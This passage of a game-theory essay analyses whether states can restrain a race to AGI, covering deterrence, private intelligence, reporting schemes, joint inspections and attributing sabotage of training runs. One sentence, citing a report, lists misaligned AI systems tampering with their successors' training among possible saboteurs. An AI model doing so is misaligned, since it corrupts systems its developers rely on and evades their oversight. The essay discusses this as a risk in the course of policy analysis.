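(1 − q)dc ≥ q(g − c)

This condition has the same form as the earlier one, with the danger of catastrophe as the punishment. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, perfect detection can sustain restraint if *g* is at most 5 times *c*. With *d* = 0.6, the limit falls to 3.4 times *c*. If the chance is 50 percent, the limits are 2 and 1.6 times *c*.

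Two other assumptions make restraint look easier than it may be. The first is that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country therefore always does better by joining a race that has already begun, and its threat to join is always credible. In Gan's model a second racer adds to the danger, so the threat can fail. The second assumption is that the probability *q* is constant, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If *q* rises, and both countries know the year in which it will become too high for restraint, backward induction applies again. Restraint will end in that year, so when *g* exceeds *c* it also fails in the year before and in every earlier one. Restraint can last if the countries are unsure of the date, so better forecasts of AI progress might weaken it.

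Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

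In Root's starting model, each state prefers sabotage regardless of what the other does. This is a problem for MAIM, which requires sabotage to be a response to racing. A state that expects sabotage anyway gains no safety by holding back, just as it gains none when *f* equals *d*. Root's finding that repetition makes things worse is consistent with the folk theorem, which shows only that patient players can cooperate, not that they will. The theorem also assumes that the game continues, which a decisive breakthrough would prevent.

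### Can a shared catastrophe deter?

Nuclear deterrence relies on the idea that a sufficiently terrible outcome makes everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails for AGI. Two states each decide when to deploy a system that may or may not be safe. Let P be the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, *k* the share of the value that goes to the state that did not deploy, I the cost of deploying and X the loss to each state if the system causes a catastrophe. The payoffs are

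leader: (1 − k)πP − (1 − π)X − I

follower: kπP − (1 − π)X

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the same term appears in both payoffs and X cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state prefers leading once P exceeds I/[(1 − 2k)π], but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when P exceeds the higher value [I + (1 − π)X]/[(1 − k)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect a loss.

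Suppose I is 1, π is one half, X is 10 and the winner takes everything. A state would rather lead than follow once P exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only when P exceeds 12. Raising X to 100 moves the second threshold to 102 and leaves the first at 2. A greater danger therefore widens the range of P in which a state would rather lead even though deploying has a negative expected value, and it does not slow the race.

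A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival is in an even worse position, because it sees deployment as a way to prevent the rival's accident. If it puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and the rival's at 45 percent, the lower threshold falls from 2 to 1. X matters again in this case, but raising it makes the problem worse, and doubling it to 20 lowers the threshold to zero. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, could speed up the race between states that each trust themselves more than their rival.

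Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff in which waiting is safe because the enemy fears retaliation. The follower's payoff is then about zero, so X no longer cancels out, and a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. With the numbers above, the threshold would be 12 instead of 2. In a short version for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that the logic of MAD "dissolves" for AGI because the winner's advantage is permanent and fatal to the loser, who cannot strike back.

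Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which is worth zero to both. Inside the suicide region, zero is better than leading, so if each state were confident that the other would wait, both would wait. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, similarly describes nuclear deterrence as a stag hunt, a game in which both players prefer to cooperate as long as each is assured that the other will. But the prize P may keep growing. If both states expect it to pass 12 eventually, each expects the other to deploy then and has a reason to deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, which pushes the threshold back towards 2. Tan's result therefore holds if the states cannot stop the prize from growing and have no way to penalize the one that deploys.

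It also explains why Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about the effect of danger. In the RAND model, restraint by both countries avoids the catastrophe, so a larger *c* favors restraint. Tan starts with a race already under way, in which a state that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. Tan allows that reliable monitoring would help while a rival was plainly far from finishing, since the leader would then have time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could make things worse, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

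### Does any retaliation survive?

Tan's algebra allows for deterrence if the penalty falls on the deployer alone. Tan shows this with a financial liability for unsafe deployment, which appears only in the leader's payoff and so does not cancel. The same result extends to retaliation. If the loser of the race had a one in ten chance of keeping a nuclear force able to inflict a loss of 50, the leader's expected loss would be 5, and the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 12. Even an uncertain second strike can therefore matter, because a winner could disregard it only if it were nearly certain that it had found every submarine and disabled every missile.

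Sabotage during the race could have a similar effect, and it does not depend on anything surviving after one side wins. Suppose sabotage cannot stop the project but causes the victim a loss of 20, and that alarms have *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1. Racing then raises the expected loss from sabotage by (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10, and the threshold rises to 22. In this example, that is also the point at which a planner who counted both states' losses would deploy. The threat's effect again depends on the gap between *d* and *f*, and if the gap is zero the threshold returns to 2.

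No finite penalty deters a state that believes the prize is unlimited. A beaten state also might not retaliate, since the winner could presumably hit back. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts are divided on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. If it did not, Tan's analogy would fail because the loser would still have the weapons that deterred the winner before.

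### Partial and temporary leads

Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero, but the follower might keep part of the value from the start or catch up later. The same formula covers both cases if a temporary lead is treated as a partial one. Suppose the leader takes everything for some years and the two states then split the value equally, with δ = 0.95 a year. The other numbers are unchanged, and there is no penalty.

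| How long the lead lasts | Follower's overall share | P above which a state would rather lead | P above which deploying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 0% | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Ten years | 30% | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Five years | 39% | 8.8 | 19.6 |
| Two years | 45% | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| One year | 48% | 40.0 | 22.9 |

If the lead is shorter than about 22 months, the suicide region disappears, because deploying is already worthwhile by the time a state would want to deploy first. With a longer lead, some of the region remains, but the race starts later than it would if the winner kept everything. Tan derives the share the follower must receive to close the region, about 45 percent with these numbers, and proposes a "windfall clause" in which the winner promises to share. The promise is weak because the winner may soon have nothing to fear from breaking it. A follower that can catch up on its own does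 not have to rely on such a promise.

Researchers disagree about whether a side that falls behind could catch up. Delaney, like MAIM's proponents, describes how a small lead could become decisive, partly because the leader could interfere with rivals' AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would allow complete domination. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, studies what the answer depends on, using a model of two economic blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have.

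Sytsma compares several stylized futures in which the leader starts six months ahead. If AI progress hits a scaling wall, the blocs return to parity. If AI systems speed up their own improvement, the gap widens rapidly. It can also widen without this self-improvement, when deployment produces experience that improves the technology and extra income that pays for more hardware. In a fourth case the gap persists but stays bounded. A six-month lead could therefore matter very little or decide the contest, depending on feedbacks that nobody has yet measured. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it. It concerns income, so a bloc that fell far behind economically might still have a working nuclear deterrent.

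How a lead grows also affects the chance of punishing it. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or avoid dominance that builds up through deployment and investment, especially if it acts while the gap is small. Such a lead would take years to become decisive and would be visible in data centers and output, which suggests a low *h*. Dominance through self-improving AI is generally hard to counter once established. MAIM's proponents fear this kind of dominance most, and a repeated game offers the least protection against it.

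States could try to make winning less decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States, regardless of who is ahead, make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. This would lower the rival's W in the earlier condition. At *d* = 0.6 and *h* = 20 percent, the truce fails with a prize of 8 but holds with a prize of 6, so a modest reduction could be enough. These measures would also help a state that had missed a secret race, which a threat of sabotage cannot do.

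Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a punishment that could be imposed after the race is over. States would agree publicly that anyone who gained an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should suffer a penalty larger than the gain, and a future superintelligence would know from this how to remedy the breach. If racers believed this would happen, W would fall below C and they would have no reason to race. But the defector would have built the system that was supposed to punish it, and a government willing to break the agreement would probably try to build a system that ignored the agreement too.

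## Private intelligence that the rival cannot see

The repeated truces described earlier rely on an alarm that both states see. But a government would learn much of what it knows about a rival's AI project from informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers, and the rival sees none of that evidence. Suppose each state has its own alarm watching the other, with a detection probability of 0.6 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1. The alarms err independently, and neither state knows whether the other's has sounded. Economists call this private monitoring. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) surveys the early research and attributes the subject's difficulty to the players' lack of common information. The theorems below come from that literature. Applying them to AI rivals is an extension, and the worked numbers are illustrations that use Gan's payoffs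 (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0, S = 0.6).

### How the threat lapses

Suppose both governments adopt the simplest plan, in which each holds back until its own alarm sounds and then races forever. Both hold back in the first year, and state A's alarm sounds at the end of it.

A expects state B to have followed the plan, so it concludes that the alarm is false. A then has to guess what B has seen. B's alarm sounds by mistake one time in ten, so there is a 90 percent chance that B has seen nothing and plans to keep holding back. If A races now, B will probably find out within a year or two and race as well, ending the truce. A could instead ignore this alarm and respond only to later ones. The table gives A's average payoff from each choice at δ = 0.9.

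| A's choice after its first alarm | If B has seen nothing (90%) | If B has also had an alarm (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back and respond only to later alarms | 1.64 | 0.94 | 1.57 |
| Race, as planned | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

A does better to ignore the alarm. B can work this out, so it knows that racing in the first year would bring no response, and it races. The plan therefore fails in its first year, and would fail the same way in any later year when both states were certain of each other's restraint.

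More accurate alarms do not solve the problem. If the false-alarm probability were 1 percent, A would be just as sure that its alarm was false and even surer that B had seen nothing. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) give this argument in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* to explain why grim trigger fails under private monitoring however precise the signals are. They credit Hitoshi Matsushima with the general theorem, which assumes that the signals err independently, that the players do not randomize, and that a player acts the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same beliefs about the other side. Under these conditions the players can only repeat an equilibrium of the single encounter, which for two AI rivals means racing every year.

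The threat of sabotage broke down in a single encounter for the same reason. When both states saw the same alarm, repetition solved the problem, because each knew that the other would race too. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) explains that players coordinate punishments through common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Private alarms do not create common knowledge even when they agree. In one peaceful year out of a hundred, both alarms sound by mistake. Both governments then have evidence that would have started a race if they had shared it, but each believes that the other has probably seen nothing.

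### Different readings of the same evidence

The two governments' private evidence can be correlated. A sudden shortage of advanced chips might make each suspect the other, even if a cloud company had caused it. If A's false alarms usually coincide with B's, A expects after an alarm that B has had one too, and racing becomes worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, A would carry out its threat after a first alarm only if B shared at least 87 percent of A's false alarms. If the alarms were independent, B would share only 10 percent of them.

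Less patient states need less agreement between their signals. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) derives the condition under which two players can both start by cooperating for certain and rely on trigger strategies. The condition never holds if the players' errors are independent. If every signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, the condition is that when one side's signal is wrong, the other side's is also wrong more than about 11 percent of the time. Just above that threshold, the discount factor must have almost exactly the right value, and the range of values that work widens only as the errors become more closely linked.

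*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) studies evidence that is nearly public, meaning that each player can be almost sure how the others have read it. If a plan depends only on the last few signals, and each player strictly prefers to follow it when the signals are public, it still works when the signals are slightly private, because the players have very probably read all the recent signals alike. Plans in which an old signal can matter forever generally break down if the private evidence varies enough in strength. Under grim trigger, for example, one government may count an ambiguous report from the third year of a truce as an alarm while the other dismisses it, and they will then disagree permanently about whether the truce is still in force.

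Two governments could follow a rule with a short memory, and it would expose few secrets if they based it on satellite images and trade records that both could buy. But a short memory limits the punishment they can threaten. Suppose the states race in any year that follows an alarm and hold back in every other year. The alarm sounds 10 percent of the time if neither state races, 60 percent if one does and 84 percent if both do. Restraint is then worth 2.34 at δ = 0.6, close to the 2.36 from the best truce with a shared alarm, but the rule works only if δ is between about 0.55 and 0.61. Below that range, states race when they should hold back, and above it they hold back when they should race, hoping to end the punishment early. Mailath and Morris cite work showing that for some payoffs, a limit on memory drastically reduces what symmetric strategies can achieve.

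### Starting with some distrust

The threat lapsed because A was certain that B had held back. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) was the first paper to show that patient players could come close to full cooperation when their private signals were only slightly imperfect. In this method, which Bhaskar and Obara extended, each player randomizes at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection. An alarm now carries information, because it may mean that the other player chose to defect from the beginning.

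With the usual alarms and δ = 0.56, each state would adopt grim trigger with probability 81 percent and race from the outset with probability 19 percent. If A holds back and its alarm sounds after the first year, the alarm is more likely to be true than false, and the chance that B is still willing to hold back falls from 81 percent to 37 percent. A then prefers to race, so its threat to race after an alarm is credible. This distrust lowers each state's average payoff to about 2.0, compared with 2.20 if both states could see both alarms and raced when either sounded.

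Patience makes this harder. With these alarms the method works only for δ between about 0.56 and 0.71. At δ = 0.9 the truce is so valuable that a state would hold back as long as it saw more than an 18 percent chance that its rival was still doing so. After several quiet years, a single alarm would lower that chance only to 39 percent, so the state would ignore it. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved more generally that if players never return to cooperation once they start defecting, very patient players end up with little more than they could guarantee themselves alone, which here is the payoff from permanent racing.

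Bhaskar and Obara get around this by making patient players behave like impatient ones. One way is to use a public random draw that sometimes restarts the game, with all past moves ignored. Two states with δ = 0.9 would need to restart in about 38 percent of years. Another way is to divide the rivalry into several separate ones that take turns. With five of them, a state that raced this year would not face a response until five years later, which no government worried about superintelligence could accept.

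The initial randomization could arise without either side deliberately randomizing. Bhaskar and Obara point out that a player could base its choice on private information about its own payoffs, which would make the choice look random to a rival who lacked that information. A government's ordinary uncertainty about whether a rival wants dominance could serve the same purpose. Diplomacy could therefore reassure both sides so thoroughly that neither took its own alarms seriously.

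### Making the rival's knowledge irrelevant

With another group of strategies, a player does not need to work out what the rival has seen. Piccione (2002), in *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999) built equilibria in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened so far. An indifferent player has no reason to withhold punishment, even if it is sure that the alarm was false. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever that player believes the others have observed.

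One such strategy, for two states with δ = 0.9 and the usual alarms, works as follows. A state that held back last year races this year with 85 percent probability if its alarm sounded, and otherwise holds back again. A state that raced last year races again with 48 percent probability if its alarm sounded, and otherwise holds back. Against a state that follows this rule and is now holding back, racing brings an immediate gain of 0.7, but the additional punishment it provokes exactly cancels that gain on average. Racing and holding back are therefore both worth 2.36, the same as the best payoff with a shared alarm. With other probabilities, the method works for any δ above about 0.57.

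The strategy resembles generous tit-for-tat, so a government could carry it out without much trouble. But A has to know B's payoffs and discount factor exactly, and B has to know A's. If racing alone gains B 0.8 instead of 0.7, B will race whenever it thinks A is holding back. If the gain is only 0.6, B prefers to hold back even after an alarm, so B's threat disappears and A can race safely.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) formalize this weakness as a theorem in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*. They look for strategies that stay optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, so that players only need to know that everyone is patient. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under perfect monitoring, but with independent private signals the only one left is permanent defection. Every other equilibrium relies on players being indifferent between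 actions, and a change in patience upsets that indifference. A government's effective discount factor depends on when it expects superintelligence, and forecasts differ by years, so two rivals are unlikely to know each other's discount factors precisely.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, raises a separate objection, that these equilibria are unstable in a population. If everyone plays a belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, some members could start to defect whenever defecting was among their equally good options. They would do better than the rest and spread, and a strategy of always defecting could then displace them. Heller shows that the equilibria Bhaskar and Obara constructed are also unstable. The argument concerns populations rather than two governments, but ministers and advisers change, and a new adviser could fairly ask why the state should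 race after an alarm when holding back was just as good.

Ely and colleagues also found that belief-free strategies support a large set of payoffs, but in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma this set is smaller than a folk theorem would allow, even when the noise is negligible. A rivalry with sabotage is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each state has a third option besides racing and restraint.

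People may cooperate for less exacting reasons. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), subjects sustained cooperation even when their signals were noisy and private. Jehiel and Samuelson offer one possible explanation. Players in their model learn from a record of earlier games that lists what people did but not what signals they had seen. If they sort that record roughly into cases with and without a defection, they find that cooperation is common where nobody has defected and rare elsewhere. They conclude that a defection would be punished, although the opponent might not notice it. Governments that reason from past rivalries could make the same useful mistake, since records of what states did become public long before records of what their spies had told them.

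### Exchanging reports

States can also tell each other what they have seen. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily reveal their observations, and proved folk theorems for them. Because the reports are public, players can base their future behavior on them alone, even though the evidence behind them is private. Theorists usually treat such reports as cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not itself lower the sender's payoff and nobody can check it.

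It is difficult to get the states to report honestly. Suppose that every year each state announces whether its alarm sounded, and that an accused state has to pause for a year while its rival advances. As calculated earlier, that pause is worth 0.7 to the rival, so each state would announce an alarm every year. If both states raced after any alarm, each would instead conceal its alarms to avoid the losses from a race. A state will report honestly only if its report does not change its own payoff.

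One penalty that meets this requirement is for the accused to give up something valuable that the accuser does not receive, for example by leaving some of its own chips idle. With the usual alarms, the loss has to be 1.4 to offset the gain from racing. A state that holds back then loses an average of 0.14 a year to false alarms, so restraint is worth 2.36, and any state with δ above 0.51 would accept the loss if refusing meant permanent racing. But if the contest is close, one country's idle chips help the other, so the accuser would again have a reason to lie.

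A third party could help because it might not care which rival was penalized. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, note that the folk theorems of the 1990s rely on conditions that can hold only with at least three players. For AI, the third party would need its own intelligence sources and no strong preference between Washington and Beijing, and few countries have both.

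In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) found that two players can almost always come close to the efficient outcome, and that delaying the reports reduces the losses from deterrence. Suppose the states report only every second year, and an accused state pays a penalty only if its rival's alarm sounded in both years. False alarms then lead to a penalty once in a hundred two-year periods. Ignoring discounting within the two years, restraint is worth 2.43 instead of 2.36. However, the penalty has to rise from 1.4 to 14, more than five years' worth of the truce, and only states with δ above about 0.9 would pay it.

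Secrecy is an advantage here because B can't see whether A's alarm sounded in the first year, as it could if the signal were public, so it doesn't know whether it is safe to race in the second. Jehiel and Samuelson explain that some strategies with long review periods need independent signals, because correlated ones would give a player clues about how its own review was going.

Awaya and Krishna use a different check on honesty. In their model, private signals agree closely when everyone cooperates and less closely when someone defects. Players report their signals and compare them, so a liar has to guess what the others will report and will often guess wrong. They show that when signals are noisy but correlated in this way, communication can achieve more than any equilibrium without it. Two governments might each trace the same shipments of AI chips and exchange their counts. A state that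 had diverted chips to a secret site would have to invent some of its figures without seeing the other's records. If honest counts matched 90 percent of the time and invented ones 50 percent, a mismatch would serve as a shared alarm with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, and the truce would be worth about 2.33.

Under most of these schemes, a state reports only that an alarm sounded, not how. Even so, a rival that was racing would learn from the accusation that it had a leak, and would look for it. If its investigation closed enough sources to lower the accuser's *d* from 0.6 to 0.4, the earlier formula implies that the value of the truce later reports could support would fall from 2.36 to 2.27. At *d* = 0.2 it would be 1.8. Intelligence agencies therefore have a good reason to resist reporting their best evidence. Chip counts are easier to exchange, since they come from records and expose no informants.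 Delaying a report gives an agency time to move a source to safety, but uses up the response window.

### When rivals cannot talk

Economists wanted to know whether players could cooperate without exchanging reports, partly because antitrust law forbids firms from exchanging them. In 2002 Kandori called the general question "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya answered it in 2011, proving that the folk theorem holds for almost every kind of private monitoring if players are patient enough and their signals varied enough. For two players with two choices each, the proof requires at least six distinguishable signals per player.

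Sugaya's proof combines the earlier methods. It divides the game into long phases, and at the start of each one, every player is indifferent between a strategy that is generous to its opponent and one that is harsh. Within a phase, players form beliefs about what the others have seen and exchange messages, which they encode in their actions because they cannot speak. Two governments using this method would have to alternate between racing and restraint in agreed patterns to tell each other what their spies had reported, and each could misread the other's patterns. The theorem shows that private evidence does not rule out cooperation in principle, but no cabinet would adopt the strategy used to prove it.

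If the states are impatient and their intelligence is poor, no strategy can make restraint worthwhile, even one that uses randomization or clever coding. This follows from the bound on incentives described earlier, which Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) proved in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*.

The requirements are much easier to meet if players can talk. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, shows that with cheap talk, patient players can sustain outcomes that are better for all of them than the equilibrium of a single encounter, if the signals can statistically distinguish between each player's possible actions. Heller adds that equilibria in which players report their signals pass a test of stability that belief-free equilibria generally fail. In these reporting equilibria, players have a strict incentive to act as agreed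 and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. Mailath and Morris also see their results as a reason to emphasize public communication.

### Hotlines and joint inspections

Rival governments, unlike cartels, can talk openly. A hotline between them would make the reporting schemes possible and would also make any accusation common knowledge. If A tells B that A's alarm sounded, both know that a response may follow, and B will not mistake that response for an unprovoked attack. B's reply is less useful, because B would deny racing whether or not it was racing.

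An offer of access is more informative than a denial, because offering access is riskier for a state with something to hide. Suppose an alarm gives A the right to request an inspection at a site it names, and a joint team of inspectors from both countries gives both governments the same report. Suppose the inspectors confirm 80 percent of real races and wrongly report a race at 5 percent of innocent sites. With the usual alarms, the chance of a confirmed alarm is 0.48 if B is racing and 0.005 if it is not. If both states respond only to confirmed alarms, the truce is worth 2.49 and needs a δ of only about 0.50. Confirmation lowers *d*, but it nearly eliminates false alarms and turns a private signal into a public one. If B refuses the inspection, both sides know it, so they can agree in advance to treat a refusal as a confirmed alarm.

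In this arrangement, A's spies determine where the inspectors look, but only the inspectors' findings justify a response. A therefore never has to publish its evidence or persuade B that its informant is reliable. But if A asks to inspect a particular warehouse, B learns that someone has talked about it. A could hide this by also requesting visits to sites about which it has heard nothing, but each of these visits would use up part of any annual quota and require B to let foreign inspectors into more of its innocent data centers.

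## Sabotage that cannot be traced with certainty

A joint inspection may establish whether a state is racing, but finding out why one of its training runs failed is much harder. The cause could be a broken chip, a rival's hackers or someone else's. A government that guesses wrong will either attack an innocent country or let a guilty one off. The American defense official William Lynn remarked in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address, while a computer virus usually doesn't. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists difficult attribution among the ways AI sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence.

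### Why training runs fail

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at Meta, estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run on 100,000 AI chips suffers a failure every 18 minutes. Software finds and clears most of these. In a run about a third that size, the difficult cases were 37 numerical errors, some from hardware that returned wrong numbers without reporting a fault. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped. A saboteur who wanted to ruin a run quietly would try to produce similar symptoms. If a saboteur had added one error that perfectly imitated the others, an investigator choosing among the 38 at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of picking it.

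*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), by engineers at TikTok's parent company, describes failures that look identical but have different causes. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance had also fired an intern who, the company said, had "maliciously interfered" with its AI training. According to Marketing-Interactive, the intern denied it and blamed another intern, and ByteDance eventually sued. A foreign intelligence service investigating a rival's hackers would have far less access to evidence than an employer investigating its own computers and staff.

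Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider several possible saboteurs, including states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They think states are the most likely to attack, but that the risk of discovery deters them, since a state that is caught faces damage to its diplomatic relations and possible retaliation. The strength of this deterrent depends on how well the victim can tell the suspects apart.

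### One aggressor gives the others cover

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem for cyberwarfare in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, not the decision itself. The signal may suggest that nothing happened or may point, rightly or wrongly, to one of the potential attackers. The defender gains by punishing the guilty state and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough that a state is guilty.

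False alarms and missed detections here concern attacks rather than racing, and the defender can also make a third kind of error, misidentification, in which it blames the wrong attacker. The Democratic National Committee had a false alarm in 2018, when it reported an apparent Russian hacking attempt that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. A case of misidentification followed a 1998 break-in to American military computers. Investigators first suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

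Applying the model to AI projects is an extension, and the following example is invented. A victim state suspects two others, its main rival and a third state, of corrupting its training runs. In any period there is one chance in three that the rival has an opportunity, one in three that the third state does, and one in three that neither does. After sabotage, the evidence points to the right state 60 percent of the time and to the wrong one 20 percent of the time, and otherwise there is none. Without sabotage, ordinary faults still produce evidence against each state 5 percent of the time. Let p₁ be the share of its opportunities that the rival uses and p₂ the share that the third state uses. If the evidence points to the rival, the chance that the rival did it is

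0.6p₁ / [0.6p₁ + 0.2p₂ + 0.05(3 − p₁ − p₂)]

Suppose the victim gains as much from punishing the right state as it loses from punishing the wrong one, so that it retaliates only if the suspect is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. Each suspect gains 5.5 from sabotage and loses 20 from retaliation. As in the mixed equilibrium between a racer and a deterrer, both suspects sabotage just often enough, at 30 percent of opportunities, to make the victim indifferent between retaliating and not. When the evidence points to one of them, the victim retaliates against it half the time. Sabotage makes the evidence 55 percentage points more likely to point to the saboteur, so it raises the chance of retaliation by 27.5 points. The expected loss is 5.5, which equals the gain.

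Now suppose sabotage becomes worth 15 to the rival. Even if retaliation were certain, the rival would lose only 0.55 × 20 = 11 on average, so it sabotages at every opportunity. Nothing has changed for the third state, but when evidence points to it, the rival is now a likelier culprit, and the chance that the third state is guilty falls from 50 to 39 percent. The victim would no longer retaliate against the third state, which therefore sabotages more often, until it uses 46 percent of its opportunities and the chance of its guilt is back at 50 percent.

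Baliga and colleagues prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. They conclude that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time, and they criticize the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. If the United States ignored its other adversaries, they would attack more, which would make China and Russia less suspect.

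Baliga and colleagues prove that their model of deterrence has only one equilibrium. Many models of crime waves, by contrast, have both a quiet equilibrium and a violent one, because more crime stretches the police and makes further crime safer. If the deterrence model had a second equilibrium with more attacks, the attacker whose rate had risen by the largest proportion would be more suspect after every signal that pointed to an attack. This is because suspicion depends on how an attacker's rate compares with everyone else's and with the rate of accidents. That attacker would therefore face more retaliation and should attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its rate had risen. In the example, the third state's own rising rate of sabotage makes it suspect again at 46 percent.

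### When better attribution helps, and when it backfires

Better evidence would clearly seem to reduce the sabotage a victim suffers. The table shows how often each suspect would use its opportunities for sabotage if the evidence changed, keeping both suspects' payoffs at their starting values.

| Change in the evidence | Sabotage traced to the right state | Sabotage blamed on the wrong state | Sabotage that leaves no evidence | Accidents blamed on each state | Opportunities used |
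|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 17% |
| Better detection, suspects as hard to tell apart as before | 75% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Most misidentified sabotage goes unnoticed | 60% | 5% | 35% | 5% | 23% |
| All sabotage noticed, but the extra cases point to the wrong state | 60% | 40% | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Baliga and colleagues prove that the first three changes never weaken deterrence. Fewer false alarms make evidence against a state more convincing, and they make a state that refrains from sabotage less likely to be punished anyway. Better engineering could reduce false alarms for AI projects. Salpekar and colleagues describe a way to repeat a stretch of training so that a healthy server gives exactly the same result each time, which exposes servers that sometimes miscalculate. If a company can explain more of its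 accidents, its government has fewer left to blame on foreigners.

Better detection works the same way if it doesn't change how easily the victim can tell the suspects apart. The victim's confidence then depends on the ratio of detected attacks to false alarms, so raising detection by a quarter has the same effect on it as cutting false alarms by a fifth.

More surprisingly, a victim can gain by overlooking attacks. Evidence that points to the wrong state doesn't help punish the guilty one, and it makes the victim doubt correct evidence. If the victim never saw the misleading cases, it could trust the rest. In the last row of the table, the victim notices every act of sabotage, but the additional cases it detects all point to the wrong state, and sabotage rises from 30 to 50 percent.

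In an example from Baliga and colleagues, better detection destroys deterrence altogether. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, evidence against Saudi Arabia is conclusive, and evidence against Israel makes Iran 76 percent sure. Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia no longer makes Iran 75 percent sure, so Iran stops retaliating against it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks produce evidence against Israel, so such evidence now makes Iran only 67 percent sure. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

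Being certain about a few attacks can also lead to more attacks, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose some evidence of an attack appears after three quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there was none. If the attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender must be 50 percent sure of an attack before retaliating, the attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. The defender now always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but that happens too rarely to deter attacks by itself. When evidence appears without the snippet, the defender is more inclined than before to think it is a false alarm. The attacker knows this and strikes at a third of its opportunities.

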